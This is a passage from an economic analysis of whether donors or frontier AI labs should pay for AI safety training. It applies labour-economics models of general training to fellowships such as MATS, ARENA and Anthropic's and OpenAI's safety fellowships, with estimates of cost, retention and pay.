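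So both theories predict that employers will pay for part of safety training when few of them are hiring. In Lazear's model, a shortage of alternative employers mainly shifts the cost from workers to firms, which supports the argument that donors are paying for training that companies would otherwise fund. In Stevens's model, rival firms still get part of the return, so private spending on training is too low. Both models also assume that the trainee already has an employer, which most fellows don't. In Lazear's model, someone certain to change employers will learn skills that suit the average employer, much as ARENA's participants do. No particular firm has much reason to pay for such training unless it gets an early chance to hire the trainees.

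### Three trainees and who would hire them

Kidd gave rough salary figures in the interview, some of them guesses. He thought a junior software engineer at a frontier lab would earn around $350,000 and that METR paid upwards of $300,000 for most roles. He thought research scientists at FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, earned roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though FAR.AI might have raised this since.

An interpretability researcher could work for Anthropic or Google DeepMind, whose published research ARENA draws on, or for OpenAI, Goodfire, the British institute or a nonprofit. That looks like Stevens's small market. But the researcher could also take an ordinary machine-learning job, so even a lone interpretability employer would have to beat that salary, and it could hold down pay only for the specialised part of the researcher's skill. Nor does every interested employer push pay up, since a nonprofit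 that can offer $150,000 doesn't raise a lab's offer of $350,000. For someone this valuable to the labs, only three or four companies may be competing on salary, even if a dozen organisations would like to hire them.

An evaluation engineer has more options. Besides METR, the labs, the British institute and Apollo Research, which also hires ARENA graduates, many software companies need people to test products built on language models. METR's pay is also not far below a junior lab salary, so this is the closest of the three cases to Becker's competitive market, and the engineer can probably recover the cost of the training from later wages. But Kidd expects AI coding tools to lower the technical skill that a safety job requires and to make management ability scarcer, in which case the most general part of the training would lose the most value.

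A policy fellow bound for government might join one of the AI institutes, a legislator's office, a think tank such as GovAI, or a lab's policy team. Much of what they learn is useful in only one country. Government pay usually follows a scale, so an agency cannot offer much more to someone who understands the technology unusually well. Suppose the fellow leaves a job paying $100,000 and later takes a government post paying $110,000. Twelve weeks without the old salary costs $23,100, which the raise takes more than two years to cover. Adding the full compute budget for a non-technical fellow extends that to four and a half years, though Kidd says most fellows spend far less on compute than MATS allows. If the post pays no more than the old job, the fellow never recovers the money.

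Hardly anyone would borrow on those terms, and an agency that paid for the training could easily lose the person to a lab. The policy fellow is therefore the best of the three for a donor to fund, provided the training is worth its cost. That is in some doubt, since Kidd says the committee that selects MATS mentors has tended to rate governance proposals lower than technical ones, even though it includes many governance researchers.

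### Credentials, contacts and a test of fit

Besides skills, fellowships and courses give people structure, motivation and job leads. Anyone can study ARENA's material free online, but participants in the summer 2026 course estimated that learning it alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks instead of five. One wrote that the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. On average, participants rated the value of working at LISA, which hosts the course, at 9.4 out of 10, and their enjoyment of the course at 8.8. By the end, six were applying for alignment jobs, and two of those openings came directly from being there. BlueDot also introduces promising participants to hiring managers.

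A programme also lets people find out whether the work suits them. The ARENA participants' confidence that technical safety was the right career rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Learning that the work is a poor fit can be just as useful. One early MATS alumnus came away feeling out of place in the field, and wondered whether that was for the better. Trainees can use this self-knowledge with any employer. By contrast, rival firms may not find out what a mentor's employer learns about a trainee, which can give that employer a reason to offer free training.

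Kidd says MATS also tries to provide credibility, through its demanding selection, a mentor's reference and a paper with the fellow's name on it. In a survey of MATS alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 32 said the program had helped them by improving their research or technical skill, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. Skill was the most common single answer, although the accompanying analysis concludes that connections and a stronger CV "dominate" and that alumni named skills less often. Contacts and credentials lead only when the CV, connections and reference answers are added together, for a total of 75 mentions, some of which presumably come from the same people.

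The analysis is unsigned, but it almost certainly comes from MATS or someone working for it, because it belongs to a set dated May 2026 that uses MATS's internal records and recommends changes to its next selection round. The survey had 123 respondents, and the analysis uses 106 of them. MATS had 446 alumni by early 2026, so roughly a quarter took part, and the analysis warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. It also links about 80% of the sample to a frontier lab, whereas Kidd had put only 24% of alumni at companies, so either the category is very broad or the sample is very unrepresentative. Alumni can also only guess why they were hired.

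An earlier MATS survey, from 2024, had 72 respondents and a response rate of 46%. Of the alumni who had got past a first interview, 49% said MATS had helped them through skills and 38% through "legible career capital", meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise. Both surveys suggest that credentials are a large part of what fellows get from MATS, though neither supports the view that they are most of it.

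A credential that employers recognise is as general as any skill. It raises the holder's pay at all of those employers, and a lab that paid for it would be helping its rivals decide whom to hire. By Becker's reasoning, the trainee should therefore pay for the credential too. Some would, since 30% of respondents in 2024 said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. The credential probably counts for less outside AI safety, where fewer employers know what MATS is.

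Part of a credential's value to its holder comes at the expense of applicants who don't have one, and a donor gains nothing from that part. The rest comes from helping employers pick better people. A good exam would be a much cheaper way to do that than a $62,000 fellowship, but an employer can probably learn things about a person from a few months of supervised research that an exam would miss. MATS found that scores on its standard coding test, which predicted who got in, had almost no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. Everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort. These figures understate how well a test can predict performance, since mentors rated only people who had already passed the selection.

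## Why firms sometimes pay for general training

In Becker's competitive market, a firm never pays for general training, but many real firms do. Acemoglu and Pischke mention consulting firms that pay new graduates a good salary while they take full-time classroom courses, and companies that send employees to business school without cutting their pay. If frontier labs are like these firms, they might fund some of the safety training that donors now pay for.

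*The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) gives the best-known explanation. In its model, a trained worker who changes jobs earns less than their full marginal product, so the firm that trained them can keep part of the return.

### When a firm gets its money back

As in the competitive case, the worker receives an amount of training *t* in the first period, at a cost of *c(t)*, and could produce *f(t)* at any firm in the second. Here the firm chooses *t* and pays for the training.

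1. A worker who leaves gets an outside wage of *v(t)*, which is less than *f(t)*.
2. By staying together, the worker and the firm gain *f(t)* − *v(t)*. They bargain over this, and the worker gets a share *b* of it on top of the outside wage.
3. With probability *q*, something separates them before the second period and the firm gets nothing.

The firm's expected profit is therefore

(1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)[*f(t)* − *v(t)*] − *c(t)*

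and it adds training until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)[*f′(t)* − *v′(t)*] = *c′(t)*

The term in square brackets is how much faster output rises than the outside wage as the worker learns more. If it is zero, the firm does no training, however much it underpays the worker. Suppose changing jobs costs workers $20,000 a year, whatever their skill. Someone who produces $200,000 can get $180,000 elsewhere. If training raises their output to $230,000, they can get $210,000 elsewhere. Their employer can underpay them by at most $20,000 in either case, so it has no reason to train them.

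Now suppose the outside wage is 80% of output. Training raises that wage from $160,000 to $184,000, and the gap between output and the outside wage grows from $40,000 to $46,000. This is wage compression, where training raises a worker's pay by less than it raises their output, and it gives the employer a reason to train. That reason may be weak, though, because the extra $6,000 a year comes to $18,000 over three years, which the employer has to share with the worker. The employer would not pay $60,000 for the training, but it might pay for a short course.

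### How much training the firm chooses

To see how far the firm falls short, let *f(t)* = 2√*t* and *c(t)* = *t*²/2, so that each extra unit of training adds less output and costs more than the last. Let the worker's bargaining share be 0.5 and the chance of separation 0.2. Then *f′(t)* = 1/√*t* and *c′(t)* = *t*, and the efficient amount of training is 1, where these are equal.

The firm chooses *t* so that 0.5 × 0.8 × [*f′(t)* − *v′(t)*] = *t*. If the outside wage equals output, the left side is zero and the firm does no training. If *v* = 0.8*f*, the condition becomes 0.08/√*t* = *t*, so *t* is about 0.19. If *v* = 0.5*f*, *t* is about 0.34. Because the cost rises with the square of *t*, the firm spends about 3% of the cost of efficient training when *v* = 0.8*f* and about 12% when *v* = 0.5*f*.

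In the case described so far, only the firm can pay for training, perhaps because the worker has no savings or doesn't trust the firm to deliver it. Acemoglu and Pischke also consider workers who can contribute. If each side decides separately how much to contribute, whichever side wants more training pays for all of it. If firms instead compete for recruits by offering packages of pay and training, each firm expects to profit later by underpaying the worker, and competition forces it to give up that profit in advance by covering part of the training cost.

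| Outside wage | Training if only the firm can pay | Training if each side decides separately | Training if firms compete with packages | Firm's share of the cost of the package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = *f* | 0 | 1.00 (worker pays) | 1.00 | none |
| *v* = 0.8*f* | 0.19 | 0.92 (worker pays) | 0.97 | 33% |
| *v* = 0.5*f* | 0.34 | 0.79 (worker pays) | 0.93 | 89% |

Wage compression increases training only when workers can't pay for it. When they can, compression lowers their return on training, so they get less of it. Even the packages fall short of 1, because a fifth of workers leave and their next employer gets part of the benefit.

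A fellow without savings is in the first case. In this example, a lab that replaced a donor would pay for some training, but far less than the efficient amount. The size of the shortfall depends on functions chosen for easy arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to any real fellowship. But there would be a shortfall with other functions too, because the firm ignores whatever part of the return goes to the worker or to the next employer.

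### Three sources of compression

**Workers who quit may not find a new job quickly**, and their next employer will also keep part of what they produce. A worker with a 90% chance of finding a job that pays half their output has an expected outside wage of 45% of output, ignoring unemployment benefits. Highly skilled workers lose more dollars this way than unskilled ones, which compresses pay.

This is a poor description of the market for established AI researchers. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) reports that the best can work almost anywhere and that rival labs try to recruit them. The description fits beginners better, but that doesn't help the case for lab funding. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found that new graduates made up only 7% of hires at the biggest technology companies, which were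 hiring less than half as many of them as before the pandemic. A good fellowship may take a graduate from no job offers to several. Training would then steeply raise the wage the graduate could earn elsewhere, and the lab that paid for it would get little back.

**The employer knows who is good.** Suppose a lab trains 100 people, of whom 60 turn out to be good researchers and 40 produce nothing useful. The lab lets the 40 go, and six of the good ones also leave for personal reasons. Other employers see 46 people looking for work and cannot tell which six are good, so they will pay each of the 46 only about 13% of what a good researcher produces. The lab can keep its other 54 good researchers by matching that pay, and the more it has taught them, the more it earns from each.

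Poaching does not easily remove the lab's incentive to train. The lab will match any rival's offer up to what the researcher is worth, so a rival can hire the researcher only by overpaying. But the incentive exists only if training raises the output of able researchers more than that of others. If it raised everyone's output by the same amount, the outside wage would rise by that amount too, and the lab would have no reason to train.

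The stigma on leavers doesn't apply to famous researchers. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work at Google DeepMind, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and Anthropic could judge his ability without DeepMind's private opinion. The stigma can apply to a 24-year-old who has spent three months on one project, because other employers have much less evidence to judge them by.

**General skills may be worth more alongside firm-specific ones.** Suppose a course in interpretability adds $30,000 to a researcher's output at most employers but $50,000 at a lab whose models and tools the researcher already knows. Other employers would raise their offers by $30,000, and the lab and the researcher would share the remaining $20,000. There would be no extra gain to share if knowing the lab's models and tools added the same amount with or without the course. Acemoglu and Pischke point out that equipment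 can have the same effect as firm-specific skill, if the firm has more of it than other firms do and they can't easily buy it.

A frontier lab has far more computing power than a nonprofit, and it has unreleased models to study. These advantages probably make a safety researcher more productive there than at METR or Redwood, and give the lab some protection against losing researchers to those nonprofits. They give much less protection against other frontier labs, which have large computing clusters and unreleased models of their own.

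Booth and Zoega (2000), in *Why do Firms Invest in General Training?*, rank firms by the quality of their staff and assume that harder tasks need better colleagues. Only the best firm can do the hardest task, only the best two can do the next hardest, and so on down to tasks that any firm can do. The best firm has no competitor for people who have learned the hardest task, so it can pay them less than they produce and is willing to train them. A lab with a clear lead might be in this position, but two or three labs at about the same level would compete for the same people.

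### Booth and Zoega's objection

Booth and Zoega later objected, in *Is Wage Compression a Necessary Condition for Firm-Financed General Training?*, that Acemoglu and Pischke's condition is weaker than it sounds. Most economists call wages compressed when the ratio of high to low pay is smaller than the ratio of high to low output. Suppose training doubles a worker's output from $200,000 to $400,000 and their pay from $180,000 to $360,000. The ratio of pay to output has not changed, so wages are not compressed in the usual sense. But the employer's margin has doubled from $20,000 to $40,000, so the employer would pay something for the training.

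Booth and Zoega distinguish absolute compression, where training widens the dollar gap between output and pay, from relative compression, where training raises the ratio of output to pay. They show that relative compression strengthens a firm's reason to train but isn't necessary. If training raises output and pay by the same percentage, the dollar gap still grows as long as the firm has enough market power to pay workers less than they produce.

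This corrects the term more than the model, because the firm's condition above is stated in dollars. The numerical example has no relative compression either, since the worker earns 90% of output at every level of training when *v* = 0.8*f*.

Wages at frontier labs can be compressed even though top researchers earn many times what beginners do. A lab that pays everyone 90% of what they produce makes $35,000 on someone who produces $350,000 and $350,000 on someone who produces $3.5 million. Equal salaries would not prove that training is profitable for the lab, either. Acemoglu and Pischke warn in their survey that a narrow spread of pay between different people does not show what would happen to one person's pay after training.

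### Apprenticeships in Germany

German apprentices learn mostly general skills. In 1991, Germany's Federal Institute for Vocational Training asked firms what an apprentice cost, including the apprentice's pay, trainers, materials and equipment. Supervisors estimated how much useful work apprentices did, and the researchers valued this work at skilled workers' wages.

These estimates may overstate the net cost of training for two reasons. Many trainers spend only part of their time on training, and the firm might employ them anyway. And if firms pay skilled staff less than they produce, as Acemoglu and Pischke's own theory implies, then valuing apprentices' work at skilled wages understates its value. The table gives the results in German marks per apprentice per year, based on figures in their survey. The last column leaves out the cost of part-time trainers and assumes that skilled staff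 produce twice what they earn.

| Employees | Full cost | Value of apprentice's work | Net cost | Net cost without part-time trainers | Lowest estimate of net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 27,473 | 12,221 | 15,252 | 1,646 | −10,575 |
| 10–49 | 28,176 | 11,465 | 16,711 | 3,609 | −7,856 |
| 50–499 | 30,344 | 12,099 | 18,245 | 8,184 | −3,915 |
| 500 or more | 35,692 | 10,311 | 25,381 | 17,886 | 7,575 |
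| All firms | 29,573 | 11,711 | 17,862 | 6,340 | −5,371 |

Small firms may have made money on their apprentices. The largest firms lost money during the apprenticeship even on the lowest estimate, so they were paying for general training and presumably expected to recover the money later. Supervisors' estimates of productivity are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to change the result for the largest firms.

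A lab estimating the cost of a fellow would have the same trouble accounting for part-time trainers. If a junior researcher on $350,000 a year spends a fifth of their time mentoring one fellow for 12 weeks, the lab gives up about $16,000 worth of the researcher's work. A senior mentor's time costs far more. A lab that treats this time as free will underestimate what fellowships cost.

Acemoglu and Pischke also found evidence that German employers profit from private knowledge of their workers' ability. Apprentices who left their training firm for military service later earned more than both those who stayed and those who left for other reasons. New employers knew why the conscripts had left, so they had no reason to suspect that the training firm had wanted to get rid of them.

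The end of a fellowship is a bit like conscription, since every fellow has to leave on a fixed date, so leaving isn't in itself a sign of low ability. But if the mentor's lab then hires some fellows, other employers may suspect that the rest are less able.

The German firms also benefited from low turnover, an advantage that few AI labs share. Studies found that young German men held a median of one or two jobs in their first ten years of work, compared with six in the United States. In the model, a firm gains less from training workers who are more likely to leave, and formal training is much more common in Germany. But countries count training differently and differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

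Loewenstein and Spletzer, whose work Acemoglu and Pischke describe, found similar evidence in the United States. Vocational courses taken outside the workplace raised workers' pay with their current employer much less than with later employers, as one would expect if the current employer was keeping part of the return.

### Free courses at temp agencies

Low turnover can't be the whole explanation, because American temp agencies also train people for free despite high turnover. *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?* (Autor, 2001) uses a 1994 government survey of 1,002 agency offices, covering about 334,000 workers. About 65% of the offices taught computer skills, such as word processing, that any client could use. Workers usually trained in unpaid time before or between assignments, so they could not pay for the training by accepting lower wages during it. They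 did not have to take a job with the agency afterwards, and turnover in the industry was more than 350% a year.

Autor's explanation is that training helps agencies attract and identify good workers. It works like this:

1. Able people learn more from a course, so they are more willing to accept slightly lower pay at an agency that offers one.
2. The agency tests them before and after the course and sees how quickly they learn.
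3. For a while, the agency knows more about them than its competitors do, so it can pay them less than they are worth.
4. Clients later hire the good ones permanently, having in effect bought the agency's judgement.

Autor found lower pay at agencies that train, as the theory predicts. Within the same city and type of work, offices that offered computer training paid about 2% less. Offices that gave free courses up front paid about 2.5% less, or nearly 5% less when he compared branches of the same company. A gap of about 1.4% would have been enough to cover the industry's spending on training.

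Autor could not assign training to offices at random, and offices that train may offer other benefits that make up for low pay. His comparison of branches removes such differences only if they apply across the whole company. But weaker staff are an unlikely explanation for the lower pay, because agencies that trained also set higher standards for recruits, which should have raised their pay.

In their survey, written two years earlier, Acemoglu and Pischke had said that these courses could not be a screening device because workers volunteered for them. Autor's view that the courses do screen workers is more convincing, because volunteering is itself a sign of motivation and the agencies he visited tested people before and after the course.

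He also found that where agencies faced more competition, they offered more free training, and the pay gap between agencies with and without training was smaller. In his model, an agency that has to give up some profit to attract workers can attract them more cheaply with training than with higher pay. Competition among labs for young talent might therefore lead them to offer more training, as long as each lab can still learn things about its trainees that other labs don't know.

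For a lab, the obvious parallel is a fellowship that serves as a long job interview, but this costs far more. Agencies spent about $118 per trainee in 1995, whereas a technical MATS fellow's stipend and compute could come to $62,000. If a lab paid that much and hired half its fellows, each hire would cost it $124,000. Suppose one in five ordinary hires failed and the fellowship prevented every such failure. A failure would then have to cost the lab $620,000 for screening alone to justify the expense. A failure could cost that much when pay packages are large and a weak researcher ties up a whole team. The expense is easier to justify if fellows also produce useful research, or if the lab can screen with a shorter programme.

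### Retention and poaching at frontier labs

Whether a lab can recover the cost of training depends partly on how long people stay. SignalFire measured the share of new staff still at each company after two years. Nolan reports a separate analysis by the British firm Zeki Data, which used public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. The last column of the table applies the earlier example to SignalFire's figures, with *q* as the share who leave within two years and an outside wage of 80% of output.

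| Company | Still there after two years | Researchers and engineers hired for each one who left | Training the company would choose in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 0.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 0.18 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 0.16 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | 0.16 |

SignalFire's figures come from LinkedIn and cover all kinds of staff, and for Meta they cover the whole company. They are also getting old. The Anthropic employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. DeepMind's position has worsened since mid-2023, when it was hiring about 12 people for each departure, according to Zeki.

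Fast growth also raises a company's number of hires per departure, even if its staff are no less likely to leave. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%. If they grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI about 21. OpenAI's rate of loss was then about three times Anthropic's, while Anthropic's 22 hires per departure were about four times OpenAI's 5.7.

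In the example, these differences in retention hardly affect how much training a company would choose, but cutting the outside wage from 80% to 50% of output raises that amount by more than four-fifths. What a lab has to pay to keep people therefore matters more than how many it keeps. A lab that kept everyone by matching every outside offer would earn nothing from training them.

The evidence here is mostly against lab funding. Of the people in Zeki's data who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Staff told Nolan that Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. SignalFire had earlier found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. DeepMind might therefore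 reasonably suspect it would be training Anthropic's future staff. Anthropic has less to fear from poaching, so it has more reason than OpenAI or DeepMind to pay for training.

OpenAI has had to spend heavily to keep staff. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a summary from early 2026, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. It had also let new employees own their stock sooner.

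A lab can have a reason to train employees who would forfeit stock by leaving, but only up to a point. Suppose a researcher earns $350,000 and would lose $100,000 in stock by leaving this year. A rival would have to offer more than $450,000 to attract them. If the researcher now produces $380,000, the lab can train them until they produce $450,000 without raising their pay, and it keeps the whole gain. Beyond that, pay has to rise dollar for dollar with output. Acemoglu and Pischke describe the same pattern under a minimum wage, where pay also doesn't rise at first as a worker improves. OpenAI has shortened the range over which training is profitable by giving employees their stock sooner.

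Anthropic's pay policy is the strongest evidence for lab funding. When Meta made huge offers to selected researchers in summer 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match them. According to OODA Loop, he thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. If a junior researcher's pay does not rise whenever their outside offers do, Anthropic keeps more of the return from training them. However, it may still have to promote them, and we cannot infer how quickly a beginner's salary rises from a policy on exceptional offers to senior staff.

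Bhaskar and Holden have a different theory that fits such a company. A firm that cannot adjust each person's pay to their ability makes more money on its better workers, so it will offer general training to attract them. In their model, the market may even provide more training than is efficient. A lab with a fixed salary scale could use a fellowship to attract able people it can't pay extra.

The law on non-compete clauses, which bar someone from joining a rival for a time, also affects the outside wage. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, enforces almost none of them. English courts have long enforced reasonable ones, so DeepMind has more scope to use them in London.

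A six-month ban without pay would take a sixth of a researcher's outside earnings over three years. Unlike a fixed moving cost, this loss grows with the researcher's salary, so it compresses pay and gives the lab a reason to train. In the numerical example, the lab would choose a training level of about 0.16. A long notice period has a weaker effect because the old employer keeps paying the researcher, who loses only the raise the new job would have brought. A rival may still lose interest in someone who can't start for months, particularly if their knowledge is going out of date. But both restrictions also make a lab less attractive to join, and a fellow with several offers could choose a lab with neither.

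### How much rivals know about a fellow

If a lab's main advantage is knowing which trainees are good, a public research paper reduces that advantage. In the earlier case of 100 trainees, suppose that papers reveal 30 of the 60 good researchers to everyone. The lab must now pay those 30 their full marginal product or lose them. It can still profit from the other good researchers who stay, but its total gain before training costs falls by almost half.

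Employers have some control over what rivals learn about their trainees. *Outplacement, Training, and Recruitment* (Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver, 2019) models firms that decide in advance how much to disclose. When training is worthwhile but expensive, a firm may do best to reveal everything about people who don't suit it and nothing about those who do. Those who leave then find good jobs elsewhere, while those who stay earn less than they could if rivals knew their ability. Trainees accept this because they could not have paid for the training up front. The paper compares this policy to the way consulting firms help departing staff find work. If there were no training to pay for, the firm would do best to reveal everything about everyone.

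A lab that wanted to profit from training would therefore have reason to recommend the fellows it doesn't want and say little about those it wants to keep. In 2025, DeepMind introduced stricter reviews and a six-month delay for some sensitive papers on generative AI. It wanted to stop competitors from using its research, but the rules may also have made it harder for them to spot its best junior staff. Zeki's founder told Nolan that departures rose at around the same time, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. Secrecy that hides researchers' ability from competitors may therefore also lead some of those researchers to leave.

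Safety fellows usually hope to publish, and a fellowship such as MATS is well known to the employers they want to join. Acemoglu and Pischke note in their survey that certifying skills can reduce the training that firms pay for, if those firms were profiting from other employers' uncertainty about how skilled their workers are. By that reasoning, donor-funded fellowships make it less profitable for labs to run their own, because a lab learns less that its rivals don't know when it hires someone whose ability MATS has already made public.

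Mentors learn things about a researcher that papers and credentials don't show. A paper with six authors, for example, doesn't show who had the idea or who fixed the experiment when it failed. MATS applications only weakly predict mentors' later ratings, so mentors evidently learn a good deal that wasn't visible beforehand. When a mentor works at Anthropic or DeepMind, some of that knowledge reaches the lab. The lab gives up some of the mentor's time, but the donor pays for the stipend and the compute. As long as this continues, a lab has less reason to pay for a fellowship just to find out whom to hire.

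## What frontier labs already spend on safety training

Donors already fund fellowships where lab staff can assess potential colleagues, but Anthropic also runs its own. In December 2024 it announced the Anthropic Fellows Program, a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would spend six months on safety research. It mainly sought mid-career engineers and other technical people who wanted to work on safety but were unsure how to move into it. Anthropic's researchers had recently finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators, and the company argued that the field needed a broader pool of people.

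The programme has grown a great deal since then, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025 by Anthropic's count. A fellowship now lasts four months. Anthropic's researchers pitch projects to the fellows, who choose one and aim to produce a paper or other public result. The fellows work mostly with open models and public interfaces, and they have no employment contract with Anthropic. When Anthropic advertised the autumn 2025 cohort, the fellows' legal employer was a separate staffing company.

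Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined Anthropic to work full time on safety. These figures are lower than the ones Anthropic gave when recruiting for 2026, which were over 80% for producing papers and over 40% for receiving job offers. But the 80% may describe only one early cohort, which is how the University of Chicago presents it to its students. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish, and some people turn down job offers. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) puts the share of fellows who receive an offer anywhere from 25% to 50%, so 35% is only a rough guide to how many of the next cohort will join.

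### What a fellow costs Anthropic

Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for compute. The table adds the time of a mentor who earns $350,000 a year and spends a fifth of the working week on one fellow, as in the earlier example. The last column divides each cost by 35%.

| | Per fellow | Per fellow who joins Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend for four months | $66,700 | $191,000 |
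| Compute | $60,000 | $171,000 |
| Total before mentor's time | $127,000 | $362,000 |
| Mentor's time (assumed) | $23,000 | $67,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $429,000 |

Because more than 35% of fellows join, stipend and compute come to at most about $360,000 per recruit at current rates. This excludes benefits, office space and the cost of selecting fellows. For 200 fellows, stipend and compute would total roughly $25 million. This is only a guide to Anthropic's actual spending, because it paid a lower rate of $2,100 a week in autumn 2025 but let some fellows stay for six months.

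The stipend is now equivalent to about $200,000 a year, 2.6 times what MATS will pay this winter. An engineer who leaves a $150,000 job for the fellowship gains nearly $17,000 over the four months, and so pays nothing towards training that would be useful to many employers. In Becker's competitive market, no firm would make such an offer.

Spending $360,000 on one recruit is roughly equal to a year's pay for a junior software engineer at a frontier lab, which Kidd guessed was $350,000. That sum is more than the annual salary in Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), which offers a safety research engineer $174,000 to $253,000 plus shares. A recruitment agency whose fee was a quarter of first-year pay would charge $87,500 to fill a $350,000 job. However, OpenAI has paid up to $1.5 million to keep one person.

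The fellows' research clearly has some value, which these comparisons leave out. If the research is worth half of the $150,000 that a fellow costs with mentoring, the remaining cost is $214,000 per recruit. If it is worth 80%, the remaining cost is $86,000 per recruit, about what the agency would charge.

Reaching 80% is hard but possible. A junior employee paid $350,000 a year, with the same compute, would cost about $177,000 over four months. If that employee's work is worth what it costs, a fellow would have to be about two-thirds as productive. Most newcomers to research probably aren't that productive, but Anthropic is selective. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants.

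### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI has announced a nearly identical program, a pilot Safety Fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get OpenAI mentors and API credits but no access to the company's internal systems. According to Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), they also receive $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for compute, exactly what Anthropic offers. Over nearly five months, that is up to about $151,000 each. The two companies presumably compete for many of the same applicants.

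OpenAI has been training people for general AI research for longer, first through programmes called Scholars and Fellows and, since 2022, through the Residency that replaced them. Residents are salaried employees who work on active projects instead of following a curriculum. *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that the Residency takes about 30 people a year from fields such as physics and neuroscience. Nearly all who perform well get a full-time offer, and by mid-2025 everyone with an offer had accepted. For 2026, Opportunity Desk (2025) lists a salary of $18,300 a month, or about $110,000 for the six months. Even if only half the residents stayed on, OpenAI would be paying about $220,000 in salary for each recruit, and it would also have had six months of work from every resident, including those who left.

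Meta's residency, described in *The Artificial Intelligence (AI) Residency Program*, was more generous. Residents spent a year learning to do research, largely as preparation for a PhD, with no full-time job attached. The last cohort Meta lists started in autumn 2023. Meta now has a mentorship scheme for doctoral students, described in *Visiting Researcher, AI Mentorship Program (PhD)*, but it covers AI research in general. OpenAI moved from a curriculum to work on its own projects, and Meta seems to have dropped its residency. Becker would expect both changes from firms that can't recover the cost of general training, although Meta may have had other reasons.

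Google DeepMind does not appear to run a safety fellowship. Its nearest equivalent is a paid placement for enrolled students, which lasts 12 to 24 weeks according to Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program*. Some of these students join safety teams. LMU Munich's *Timo Kaufmann at Google DeepMind as a Student Researcher* (2026) reports that a doctoral student from Munich began a six-month placement in June 2026 on the team that studies how people can supervise very capable models. DeepMind also funds outside research. It and several partners are jointly offering up to $10 million in grants, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026).

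| Company | Programme in 2026 | Who can join | Specific to safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fellows Program | Strong programmers with the right to work in the US, UK or Canada | One track of five |
| OpenAI | Safety Fellowship | Outside researchers and engineers | Yes |
| OpenAI | Residency | People from other fields | No |
| Google DeepMind | Student Researcher Program | Enrolled students | No, but safety teams take some |
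| Meta | AI Mentorship Program | Doctoral students | No |

### Anthropic's other fellowships

Anthropic's fellows can now choose subjects other than safety. USC Viterbi (2026) also lists tracks in security, reinforcement learning, the performance of machine-learning systems, and economics and policy. Rumage lists the same stipend for all the tracks.

Reinforcement learning and systems performance mostly help a company make its models more capable or cheaper to run. If Anthropic pays as much to train people for that work as for safety research, its reasons for funding safety training are probably not specific to safety. These tracks also show that a lab will pay for training in subjects where it can't rely on a safety donor to pay instead. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic published the number of places in each track.

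Anthropic pays much more for expertise that people already have. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes two other fellowships, one for scientists and engineers and one for scholars in fields such as philosophy and law. These fellows receive $100,000 to $167,000 for four months on fixed-term contracts, 1.5 to 2.5 times the safety stipend. They write difficult tests and build datasets for Claude, Anthropic's model, and Anthropic already uses an earlier group's work to train it.

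Most of these people have PhDs, so some of the gap reflects what they could earn elsewhere. But safety fellows also get benefits the experts need less, such as close mentoring and a first paper in the field. They may accept a lower stipend in exchange than Anthropic would otherwise have to offer. An engineer who could already get a $350,000 lab job gives up about $50,000 by taking the fellowship.

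### Who pays for a MATS fellow

Donors fund MATS, and the labs contribute staff as mentors. Mentors are unpaid volunteers, and MATS regards them, rather than the fellows, as its main client. They make the final decision on which fellows they take, and MATS finds it much harder to recruit strong mentors than strong fellows.

A mentor who gives each fellow five hours a week for 12 weeks spends 60 hours on each. That time is worth $10,500 if the mentor earns $350,000 for 2,000 hours of work a year, and $30,000 if the mentor earns $1 million. The donor's share, up to $62,000 for stipend and compute, is larger than the value of the mentor's time unless the mentor earns more than about $2 million a year.

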